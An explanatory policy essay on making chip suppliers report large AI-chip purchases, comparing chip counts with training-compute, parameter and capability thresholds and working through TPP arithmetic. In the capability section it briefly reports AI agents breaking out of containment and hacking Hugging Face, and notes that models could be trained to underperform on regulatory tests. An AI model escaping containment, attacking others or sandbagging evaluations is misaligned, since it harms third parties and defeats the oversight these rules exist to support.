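# Enforcing GPU-count reporting thresholds through chip suppliers

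## What a GPU-count threshold is and who would report

A GPU-count reporting threshold is a rule that requires someone to tell the government when a company acquires or controls more than a set number of AI chips, which are processors designed for the arithmetic of artificial intelligence. The best-known AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and people in the field use "GPU" loosely for all of them, including Google's TPUs. Depending on the rule, either the company that holds the chips or the companies that make them, sell them or rent them out may have to report. Researchers repeatedly consider making suppliers report because there are few important ones and most are American.

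Parts of the idea are now law. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule on advanced chips. The rule exempts US-headquartered recipients in five countries from licensing but requires them to report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

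A cloud company that wants 4,000 AI chips for a new data centre in Texas will probably buy them already installed in servers. At eight chips per server, the server maker would deliver 500 machines. Michael Dell, whose company is one such server maker, told investors in September 2026 that it wants to see a specialist cloud provider's own customer contracts before it agrees to supply AI servers, according to Observer's *Michael Dell Races to Deliver a $132 Billion A.I. Server Backlog* (2026). Dell also checks that buyers have capital, land and power, and reviews their finances again before production begins. So before any servers are built, at least one supplier has the buyer's name, the size of the order and a fair idea of who will use the machines.

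That supplier could tell the government when it takes the order or when it ships. The cloud company could report when the servers arrive, and again when it rents them out. The timing matters because large orders often arrive in instalments. Corvex, a small cloud firm, installed one cluster of Nvidia chips over three quarters of 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *MOVE Stock Soars After Corvex Expands Nvidia Blackwell GPU Deal*, 2026). A rule that counts orders would catch a deal like this when it is signed, while one that counts installed chips might not catch it until half a year later. Corvex identified its customer only as a "leading AI company", so the public knows who owns the chips but not who uses them.

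### What the government learns from a count

Training a large model takes so much arithmetic that many chips must share the work to finish in a reasonable time. Engineers measure a chip's speed in operations per second (FLOP/s) and a model's training compute in total operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s. If it sustains 40% of that, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 nearly 8,000 years. Ten thousand H100s would need about nine and a half months, and 30,000 would need a little over three. The chips also need fast links to one another. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large runs as using hundreds or thousands of specialised chips with high-bandwidth connections, running for weeks or months.

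A large holding of chips is therefore a rough sign that the holder could train a large model, but it is weak evidence of whether the holder will. As Shavit pointed out, training a criminal model takes the same hardware as training a beneficial one and differs at most in the code and data.

A reporting threshold also doesn't prohibit any sales. The government learns about a sale, but the sale doesn't have to wait for official approval, as it would under a licence. *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, a 2024 report by the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that chip registration would not by itself slow innovation because it restricts nobody. The report concedes that registration would make later restrictions easier to impose, such as a cap on one organisation's computing power. People who oppose such caps therefore have a reason to oppose registration too.

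### The path of a chip from designer to user

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists the documents an auditor could use to trace an exported chip. The table below matches those documents, and the ordinary business records related to them, to the steps of a sale.

| Step | Record it leaves | What the record shows about the eventual holder |
|---|---|---|
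| Designer (Nvidia, AMD) | Orders to the foundry; invoices to its own customers | The name, if the holder buys direct; otherwise only the partner in between |
| Foundry (a factory company such as TSMC, which makes chips to others' designs) | Production and shipping records for wafers | Nothing; the foundry's customer is the designer |
| Packager, which cuts up the wafers and encases the chips | Batch counts and chip identifiers | Nothing |
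| Server maker (Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo) | Purchase order, commercial invoice, serial numbers | Usually the name and site, unless a distributor is the buyer |
| Distributor or reseller | Its own purchase orders and invoices | The next buyer, who may resell |
| Carrier | Air waybill or bill of lading; for exports, a government filing | The parties to the shipment and its contents |
| Data centre operator | Receiving report and inventory log | What arrived, and where it went |
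| Cloud customer | Rental contract and usage bills | Who is using the chips |

Some customers buy from Nvidia directly, some from a server maker and some through distributors. Avellar and Grunewald name three big distributors (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), which seldom sell to end customers and work through a much larger and more scattered set of small resellers. A supplier's knowledge declines fastest in this part of the chain. Its legal responsibility is also more limited there. Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller means to divert the chips, that is, to send them to a place or use other than the authorised one. However, BIS guidance obliges them to follow up warning signs, so they cannot avoid responsibility by ignoring those signs.

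The foundry and the packager cannot identify the data centre where the chips will end up, but they have good reason to know who designed them. Under the November 2026 rule, whether they need a licence to pass on certain advanced chips depends on the designer, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Their counts also give an upper limit on how many chips anyone later in the supply chain can have.

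Chip designers seem to have influence beyond the companies they invoice. Observer, citing the Financial Times, reported that in late November 2026 Dell told buyers in four Southeast Asian countries it could not ship their servers, because Nvidia had instructed its partners to hold machines containing its chips while they worked through the new rule. Nvidia could give that instruction without having a list of its partners' customers.

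Most of these records are in private files. The exception is the export filing, which the exporter or its freight forwarder must submit electronically before the goods leave the United States. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can all read it. A domestic sale requires no export filing, so nobody has to submit the records for the 4,000 chips in Texas, even though a regulator could use them to answer most of its questions.

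### Buyer reporting and supplier reporting

Under buyer reporting, whoever holds the chips reports them. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required this, in October 2023, and President Trump later revoked it. Companies had to report the existence, location and total computing power of any potential large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will also have to disclose GPU imports and power use, according to *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

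Supplier reporting puts the duty to report on those who make, sell or rent out the chips. Sastry and colleagues cite a similar US rule for cash, which requires a business to file a tax form when a customer pays it over $10,000 in cash, whether all at once or through several related transactions. The business must file even if the customer objects, and the rule includes related transactions to stop people from avoiding the report by splitting a payment.

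A buyer knows how many chips it has bought from all its suppliers, where they are, and which it has since scrapped or sold, while each supplier knows only about its own sales. If the threshold is 5,000 chips and a company buys 2,000 from each of three suppliers, it holds 6,000, but no single supplier has sold it enough to trigger a report. Someone would have to add up the sales from all three to catch this, so suppliers would need to record, and perhaps submit, sales below the threshold.

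A worse defect of buyer reporting is that the government can't tell a company that hides its chips from one that has none unless it already suspects the company. There are few suppliers and the government knows where to find them, so it would notice if one failed to report. But suppliers also have a financial interest in keeping their customers happy. Dell has said that most of its AI server revenue comes from a relatively small number of large customers, which are the customers most likely to cross a threshold and the ones Dell would least want to upset.

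If both companies report, an inspector can check one report against the other. Suppose the server maker reports selling 4,000 chips to the cloud company, and the cloud company reports receiving 2,500. Either someone made a mistake or 1,500 chips are unaccounted for, and the inspector knows which two companies to call. With only the buyer's report, the figure of 2,500 would have looked complete. If the buyer instead reports more chips than the server maker sold it, that suggests the buyer got some second-hand or that some supplier isn't filing.

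Comparing suppliers' and buyers' lists also makes it possible to estimate roughly how many sales are missing from both, which can't be done with one list alone. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Suppose suppliers report 90 large sales, buyers report 80, and 72 appear on both lists. Suppliers then reported 72 of the buyers' 80 sales, or 90%. If suppliers report 90% of all large sales, their 90 imply a total of about 100. The two lists together contain 98 different sales, so about two are missing from both.

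All of this depends on the two reports being independent. If the supplier copies its figure from a form the buyer filled in, there is effectively only one report. If the buyer and supplier collude to hide a sale, it will be missing from both lists and the estimate above will be too low.

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires holders to report their chip clusters. Authorities then collect several years of sales records from chip makers, distributors and server makers to check whether the holders reported everything, and international inspectors spot-check samples of the sales data. The treaty's aims go far beyond reporting, but this part would work just as well under a modest domestic rule.

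### Where the idea came from

Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as among the first to draw attention to computing power as a means of governing AI. Shavit's 2023 paper developed the idea of a supplier-side record. Shavit wanted inspectors to examine a random sample of a company's chips for traces of forbidden training runs. Sampling fails if the company can keep the chips it used for those runs in an undeclared stockpile, so inspectors need a full list of chips and their owners, which Shavit called a chip-owner directory.

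The directory would start at the foundries, where chips are easiest to count because, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make them at the 14-nanometre scale or finer. Packaging plants are more scattered, so each holder would be responsible for any chips that went missing while it held them. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would link its unique ID to that owner and be updated whenever the chip changed hands or broke. Shavit thought data centre operators, who buy most of these chips, could easily report transfers, and was willing to exempt the small share that individuals buy.

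Other early proposals combined reporting with control. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) proposed tracking advanced chips and requiring a licence to bring large numbers of them together. He warned that without tracking, undeclared computing power could make other rules moot. A forum post, *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, started from Nvidia's dominance of the market. It proposed that AI chips stop working unless they receive a periodic approval signal, which owners would lose if they could not show an auditable chain of custody. The proposal would be lenient with a company that has 16 H100s and concentrate on one with 140,000. A commenter objected that whoever controls the signal has a kill switch over any critical infrastructure that runs on large numbers of GPUs. This is a serious objection to the approval signal, but it does not apply to a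 simple reporting requirement.

Sastry and colleagues proposed a version without the switch, an international chip registry. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a ledger, which authorities could audit to detect diversion and assign liability for it. They worried about privacy and misuse by oppressive governments, and suggested limiting the tracking to certain chips or certain volumes of chips. A threshold on quantity limits tracking by volume, which spares small buyers from reporting but leaves the record incomplete.

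The United States could build some parts of a chip registry on its own more easily than others. Convergence Analysis estimated that registering chips at manufacture would need the cooperation of only two or three American vendors. Reporting every later transfer, including sales between two foreign companies, would require a drastic expansion of US export law and would annoy allies. This is encouraging for a threshold aimed at first sales by large suppliers.

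People who work on export controls arrived at a similar proposal through their work on smuggling. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2024) observed that neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials had a reliable way to know who holds AI chips after export. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) included draft regulatory text for a chip notification requirement.

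Shavit's reason for counting chips and not models was that large training runs leave a big physical and logistical footprint and mostly happen at sizable organisations that can comply with rules. A year later, Sastry and colleagues made the comparison explicit, arguing that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because they are easy to share, while AI hardware is tangible and comes from an extremely concentrated supply chain.

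## Why chip purchases are easier to check than model size

Most lawmakers who want to regulate powerful AI models have chosen to measure training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. President Biden's revoked order set its main reporting threshold at 10^26, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. California's SB 53, a transparency law for the most advanced ("frontier") models, took effect in January 2026 and also uses 10^26, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

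A rule could instead target model size, which strictly means the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Regulators could also test what a model can do, or count the chips a company holds without examining its models.

The table applies four tests to each target. The last test matters because a company that can choose its own definition can often choose whether it falls above or below the reporting threshold.

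| Target | Can an outsider observe it? | Who else has a record? | Does it exist before training starts? | Can the developer redefine it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | Only if the developer publishes the model | Usually nobody | Only as a plan | Yes, by choosing which parameters to count |
| Training compute | No, outsiders have to estimate it | The cloud provider, if the developer rents its chips | Only as a plan | Yes, by choosing which stages of training to count |
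| Measured capability | In part, once there is a model to test | Outside testers, if the developer lets them in | No | Yes, by choosing the tests or training for them |
| Chips held | Large sites are visible, exact numbers are not | Sellers, shippers and server makers | Yes | Only at the edges, for instance by using subsidiaries or renting |

### How far off outside estimates can be

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train the company's Claude models had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. People who follow the industry closely had wrongly placed some of these models above that figure, which is a legal threshold.

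Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of this kind on the forum LessWrong, explained how the news changed one of them in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models initially took about 3 × 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data, a token being a word or part of a word. The old guess fits a model with 650 billion parameters in use at a time and 120 tokens of data per parameter:

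6 × (650 billion) × (120 × 650 billion) ≈ 3 × 10^26

The new guess is 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which puts compute at about 7 × 10^25. The parameter estimate fell by less than a third, but the compute estimate fell by about three quarters. The amount of data depends on the number of parameters, so any error in that number affects the compute estimate twice. The lower parameter count alone cuts the compute estimate by about half, and the drop from 120 tokens per parameter to 60 halves it again. Nesov had no direct evidence for either figure and worked backwards from prices, profit margins and assumptions about how efficiently the hardware runs.

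The phrase "in use at a time" raises another problem, because many large models send each token through only part of the network. Nesov assumes that about one parameter in eight is active, so 450 billion active parameters would mean about 3.6 trillion in total. A law that limited parameters would have to specify whether it meant total or active ones, and if it meant active ones, developers could comply by making their models sparser. They could also shrink a finished model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions pruning, which deletes parameters, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one. Techniques like these can reduce the computing a model needs without making it worse.

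Operation counts are also ambiguous. Nesov's estimate of the operations fell by a factor of four, but the estimate of the hardware only halved, from the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to 25,000. This is because Nesov now thinks Anthropic trained the model with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and an H100 processes 16-bit numbers at about half the speed. Two developers can therefore use the same chips for the same time and report totals that differ by a factor of about two.

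Anthropic contacted a writer after publication to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note from the writer that Willison reproduced in March 2025.

The true figures are probably no easier to check now. Kaplan's numbers come from Anthropic, as would any others. We have some reason to believe them, since Anthropic is arguing for a rule that would hurt it. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company has recommended since June 2026 that the legal threshold drop to 10^25 FLOPs, and that this might affect Anthropic more than most developers, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures, and a state agency without inspection powers is unlikely to do better.

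When a developer rents chips, the cloud company has a record of the chip-hours it billed, and a regulator could convert those hours into an approximate number of operations. However, the bill doesn't separate the final training run from earlier experiments, and a developer that owns its chips doesn't get a bill.

The timing of a training run is also hard to check. Developers plan their compute well before a run, so they know in advance whether they will cross a reporting threshold, but those plans are private. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objected that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see the run begin. A server maker, by contrast, knows the day its machines leave the factory, which is usually well before anyone trains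 a model on them.

### Whether fine-tuning counts

Developers train a large model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. This has been by far the largest stage for most of the field's history. Developers then fine-tune the model on narrower data and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers, to improve it at tasks such as coding and mathematics. Developers and regulators disagree about how much of this counts as "training compute".

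*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for which compute to count toward a model's total. Estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, not test runs or anything done afterward. The EU AI Act counts all compute used to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. Under SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Otherwise, the result would have counted as a derivative of the original.

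Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pretraining, 1 × 10^25 on generating data and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The usual convention counts only pretraining, which puts the total below a 10^26 threshold, while the European method counts all three stages and gives 1.1 × 10^26, which is above it. The developer could defend either number in good faith. The same question came up about Kaplan's own figure within a day, and Anthropic had to clarify that the figure included the later stages, as backslashN noted.

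The argument for leaving fine-tuning out is that it used to take little compute and that many people other than the original developer do it. A small company that adapts someone else's model may not know how much compute went into the original, yet a cumulative rule would require it to report that figure. The argument for counting fine-tuning is that the later stages add a lot to a model's performance. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that many such enhancements improve a model as much as five times the training compute would, and some as much as twenty times. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could then perform like one trained with 10^26 or more.

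The figures that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 support counting the training done after pretraining. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before those later stages begin (lower is better). OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, yet they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability, as IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) reported from Kaplan's post. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly identical losses scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The test set-ups differed, so small gaps may mean little, but the 15-point gap between GPT-4o and o1 is hard to attribute to that alone. A rule that counted only pretraining would have missed most of what changed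 at OpenAI between 2023 and late 2025.

Even the broadest definition leaves out improvements that require no training, such as better prompts or more compute spent on each answer. The article proposes a safety margin, a threshold low enough to allow for later improvements. That would help with the risk, but regulators would still depend on the developer to report how much compute it had used.

An H100 counts as one chip whether its owner uses it for pretraining, reinforcement learning or failed experiments, so the owner can't lower the chip count by reclassifying the work.

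### Testing what a model can do

Capability is closer than any of the other targets to what worries lawmakers, and a 2026 incident is a good argument for measuring it. OpenAI's AI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish blamed the law's 10^26 compute threshold. The law's separate test of how serious an incident must be could also have excluded this one, and McCandlish presumably cannot check OpenAI's compute. Still, if the compute threshold did exclude a successful hack by an AI system, it is badly placed.

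Capability is the hardest of the four to measure. Test scores can change because of small changes to a prompt or because test questions leaked into the training data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that no standard method exists, so two competent testers can reach different conclusions about the same model. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is far harder than showing that it has one. Developers could also train a model to do badly on the tests that trigger regulation. Nobody can run these tests until the model exists, and by then the developer has spent the money and may have a dangerous system on its servers.

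Access to evidence is another obstacle. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR interviewed staff and saw test scores for unreleased models. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster.

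That is a real reason for secrecy, but it also limits what the episode shows, because a government could demand the same evidence and keep it confidential. The government would still lack a second source. METR had to rely on data and interviews that Anthropic supplied, and an official inspector would too. An inspector who doubts a company's chip count, however, can ask the server maker.

### What developers now disclose

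Developers publish more than they used to. In November 2026, OpenAI released its history of pretraining loss, going back to GPT-3.5, and proposed that laboratories use the measure to agree on common limits. Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own history. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company has also begun to report the share of its research that AI does, how well staff oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal systems so that they can check such numbers.

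These disclosures are useful, but it is difficult to base a rule on them. Laboratories measure loss on different datasets and tokenize text differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, as the blogger thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Training compute, the quantity the laws use, remains a trade secret at most companies. Anthropic gave an upper bound for most of its 2026 models rather than individual figures.

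SB 53 tries to manage this dependence by letting frontier companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify what they are told. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes and defends this approach. To help keep disclosures honest, the law allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer makes a materially false statement about its compliance. Large developers are defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

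Heavier penalties for lying would probably make self-reported compute figures more reliable. Tech Trenches found it credible that Anthropic had delayed its training run, because the company had also mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a regulator would still have trouble detecting false figures, which is easier with a chip seller's records.

### The four properties of computing hardware

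Sastry and colleagues gave the fullest argument for regulating hardware. They rated computing power high on four properties: how detectable, excludable and quantifiable it is, and how concentrated its supply chain is. They gave the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and talent) no high ratings. Some of these properties help a reporting rule more than others.

Large AI supercomputers are hard to hide because they use so much power and space. Sastry and colleagues give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s. A machine with eight of these chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling. At the same rate, the Texas cloud company's 4,000 chips would need only about 5 megawatts. The large cloud companies' data centres mostly exceed 100 megawatts, so one of them could house those 4,000 chips without anyone outside noticing. Some sites may also be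 underground or inside other industrial buildings, and developers may learn to spread training across many small sites. Regulators therefore need purchase records to enforce a threshold in the low thousands of chips, even though they could find the biggest clusters by their power and space use.

**Excludability.** Whoever has a chip can stop other people from using it, and two users can't have the same capacity at the same time. The same isn't true of an algorithm. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA encryption in the 1970s. Excludability helps with enforcing a reporting rule in two ways, even though the rule itself doesn't exclude anyone. Because chips can't be copied after they're sold, an inspector can add up sales and holdings and expect the totals to agree, which would be hopeless with copies of a model. A supplier can also refuse the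 next order from a customer who won't provide the information a report requires.

**Quantifiability.** People can count chips, and each type has a published speed, memory size and connection bandwidth. Sastry and colleagues rate hardware high on quantifiability and trained models low. They also distinguish measuring hardware from measuring how much compute went into a model, which they say still lacks a full standard. Their high rating for hardware therefore doesn't carry over to a law with a 10^26 threshold for training compute, even though both use the word "compute". Converting a chip count into possible training runs also requires assumptions about speed and time, which a rule can avoid by requiring only the count.

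Supplier reporting is practical for now because a few companies dominate the chip supply chain, though their shares can change. In 2020 the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Nvidia's share of data centre GPU design was above 90% in the years before the paper came out.

Sastry and colleagues also rate trained models high on concentration. Only a few dozen organisations work at the frontier, so a regulator could question all of them. The chip market differs because the few companies in it are not the ones whose models the regulator is worried about. A chip seller has commercial reasons to please its customers, but it keeps invoices and serial numbers for its own purposes, and falsifying them would mean taking a legal risk for someone else's benefit. The four properties would be much less useful to a regulator if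 every AI developer made its own chips.

### What an accurate count leaves out

A regulator could know exactly how many chips a company holds and still know very little about what it is building, partly because algorithms keep improving. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms contribute as much as a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 chips to train would take one-sixteenth as many, or 625, three years later, even if chips got no faster. A reporting threshold of 5,000 chips would then apply to the first company to build the model but not to companies that reproduced it three years later.

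backslashN thought Kaplan's disclosure was very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because a developer might soon be able to train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Another commenter drew the conclusion that secret projects are easier than the designers of such agreements had assumed. Nesov's answer was that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. By Nesov's guess Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and the improvements since then are worth a factor of about three, so repeating it would still take 10^26. Kaplan, too, still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. That is some comfort for a year or two, but another factor of three would bring the requirement to about 3 × 10^25.

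Some dangerous models need too few chips for any plausible threshold on chip purchases to flag the people using them. For example, researchers reversed MegaSyn, a tool for designing drugs, to look for toxic molecules. It found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents.

The other reason is that the same chips can train a model, serve customers or run scientific simulations. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a training run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000. A regulator with a perfect count would have concluded that OpenAI could attempt such a run. But the model OpenAI released that summer, GPT-5, used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. One estimate put 44% of the company's compute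 into answering users' requests. Older estimates that Sastry and colleagues cite from Nvidia and Amazon put the share of such work at 80% to 90%. Nobody outside a company can tell which figure applies to it, so a regulator would have to rely on the developer's own answer.

The usual reply is that a report is only meant to tell regulators where to look. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly defends training compute thresholds as a filter that triggers further scrutiny. This reply works well against the objection that chips have many uses. If a company reports 4,000 chips and turns out to be running weather simulations, it spends a few hours answering questions and the regulator can move on.

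Regulators can also use a chip count to rule companies out. A firm with 500 H100s would need more than six years at peak speed to perform 10^26 operations, so unless it rents more chips elsewhere, a regulator can safely believe its claim that it hasn't trained a model with that much computation. If a firm with 30,000 H100s makes the same claim, the regulator can't tell from the chip count whether it is true.

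The reply is much weaker against better algorithms. A filter has to pass dangerous cases on to the next stage, and a small, efficient cluster falls below the threshold and never gets there. Regulators can lower the threshold, as Anthropic now recommends for training compute, but then they have to deal with many more companies. Two models had exceeded 10^23 operations in 2017, and more than 200 had by the time *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* came out. Regulators can instead add a criterion that doesn't depend on cluster size. The European Commission, for example, can designate a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities even if it falls below the compute threshold, though someone has to notice the model first.

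The case for counting chips is that, for large first sales, the count is easier to check than any figure about a model, because a company other than the developer has the records before training starts. Capability tests measure a model's danger more directly than chip counts do, and an honest figure for training compute would also be more informative. To find dangerous models, a regulator with a reliable list of large chip holders would still have to visit them, ask what they were training and test the results.

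## How a threshold is set and counted

A regulator has to decide what counts as large before it can list the large chip holders. Setting the threshold at a number of chips, such as 5,000, is the simplest rule, but it works poorly because AI chips differ so much in performance. Nvidia's B300 rates 3.4 times as high as its older H100 on the scale used in US export rules. A company with 4,999 B300s would not have to report, even though its chips would have the same rated performance as about 17,000 H100s. A company with 5,000 H100s would have to report. The rule would also give buyers near the threshold a reason to choose fewer, more powerful chips.

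American regulators therefore usually add up computing power instead of chips. Their unit is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS also uses to decide which individual chips need an export licence.

### Total processing performance

National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula in words, which come to:

TPP = 2 × (multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions) × (bit length)

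A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Training a neural network consists mostly of repeating this step. Engineers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the formula starts with a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

An H100 can perform about 495 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers:

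2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832

On 8-bit numbers the chip performs twice as many operations, but each counts for half as much, so its TPP is again 15,832. A plain count of operations would have doubled, so TPP is harder to manipulate through the choice of number format.

The B300, the newest Nvidia chip for which National Law Review gives a figure, has a TPP of 54,000. It reaches this on 4-bit numbers, at 6,750 trillion steps per second:

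2 × 6,750 × 4 = 54,000

The B300 processes 8-bit numbers only as fast as the earlier B200, whose TPP is 36,000. For a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers, each B300 therefore does the work of about 2.3 H100s, rather than the 3.4 implied by the official figure.

TPP also leaves out memory. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has more memory and can read it faster, which matters a lot for large models. When BIS (2026) eased its policy on sales to China in January, it limited the change to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named AMD's MI325X as a chip that qualifies. Its TPP is 20,919, so BIS seems to have set the limits to fit products already on sale.

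A licence applicant calculates the "aggregate TPP" of a group of chips by adding up each chip's TPP, according to the copy of the export regulations on CustomsMobile. The Texas cloud company's 4,000 chips would total about 63 million TPP if they were H100s and 216 million if they were B300s.

Chips with a TPP below 1,600 don't count, because the November 2026 rule applies to chips on the export-control list and no processor that weak is on it. A company could own 10,000 chips with a TPP of 1,500 each, for a combined TPP of 15 million, and its official total would be zero. Running that many weak chips as one machine would be inefficient, so this gap probably does little harm for now.

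### The main thresholds compared

Dividing a TPP threshold by 15,832 converts it into H100s. The table does this for the November 2026 rule and for BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule and has rescinded it. The table also covers the White House's *Executive Order 14110* and the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty uses H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

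| Threshold | In H100s | Rule | What it triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Draft treaty, 2025 | A ban on keeping more than this outside a monitored facility |
| 3.2 million TPP in a shipment | About 200 | Diffusion Rule | The exporter had to notify BIS |
| 12 million TPP | About 760 | November 2026 rule | Suppliers need a licence if a data centre gives companies from China and other restricted countries access to more than this |
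| 26.9 million TPP a year | About 1,700 | Diffusion Rule | The buyer had to notify BIS and could get no more chips that year under the exemption for small orders |
| 253 million TPP | About 16,000 | Diffusion Rule | A supplier to an allied country had to send BIS the buyer's promise to follow the rules |
| 790 million TPP in a country | About 50,000 | Diffusion Rule | The default limit on licensed chips in that country through 2027 |
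| 10^20 operations per second | About 50,000 or 100,000 | Executive order, 2023 | The holder had to report the cluster to the government |

Most of these figures were mainly for purposes other than reporting. The 12 million figure is the threshold for needing a licence, and the monthly supplier reports in the same rule are a separate requirement. But each figure reflects a judgement about how much computing power deserves official attention, and the highest is thousands of times the lowest.

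The number of GPUs needed to reach the executive order's threshold depends on the number format, which the order did not specify. A cluster needs about 100,000 H100s to reach 10^20 with 16-bit numbers and about 50,000 with 8-bit ones. The gap is wider for newer chips, with about 44,000 B300s needed at 16 bits and 7,400 at 4 bits. The order did specify operations "for training AI", so a company that trains with longer numbers could argue that 4-bit speeds are irrelevant. A threshold in TPP would have avoided most of this argument.

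The draft treaty's threshold is so low because the treaty is meant to stop secret training, not to find the leading laboratories. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10^22 operations and ban those above 10^24. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would reach 10^22 operations in about 18 days and 10^24 in five years. The treaty's training cost estimates use 50% of peak speed and 8-bit numbers, which would shorten those times to about a week and two years.

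### From chips to a training run

The link between a chip count and a training run is one multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve over the whole run. It is always well below 100%, because chips wait for data and for one another, and some of them break. At 40% utilisation, one H100 working with 16-bit numbers for 90 days performs:

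(9.9 × 10^14 per second) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 3.08 × 10^21 operations

A run of 10^26 operations in 90 days needs about 32,500 H100s. The 12 million TPP threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in that time and take more than ten years to reach 10^26.

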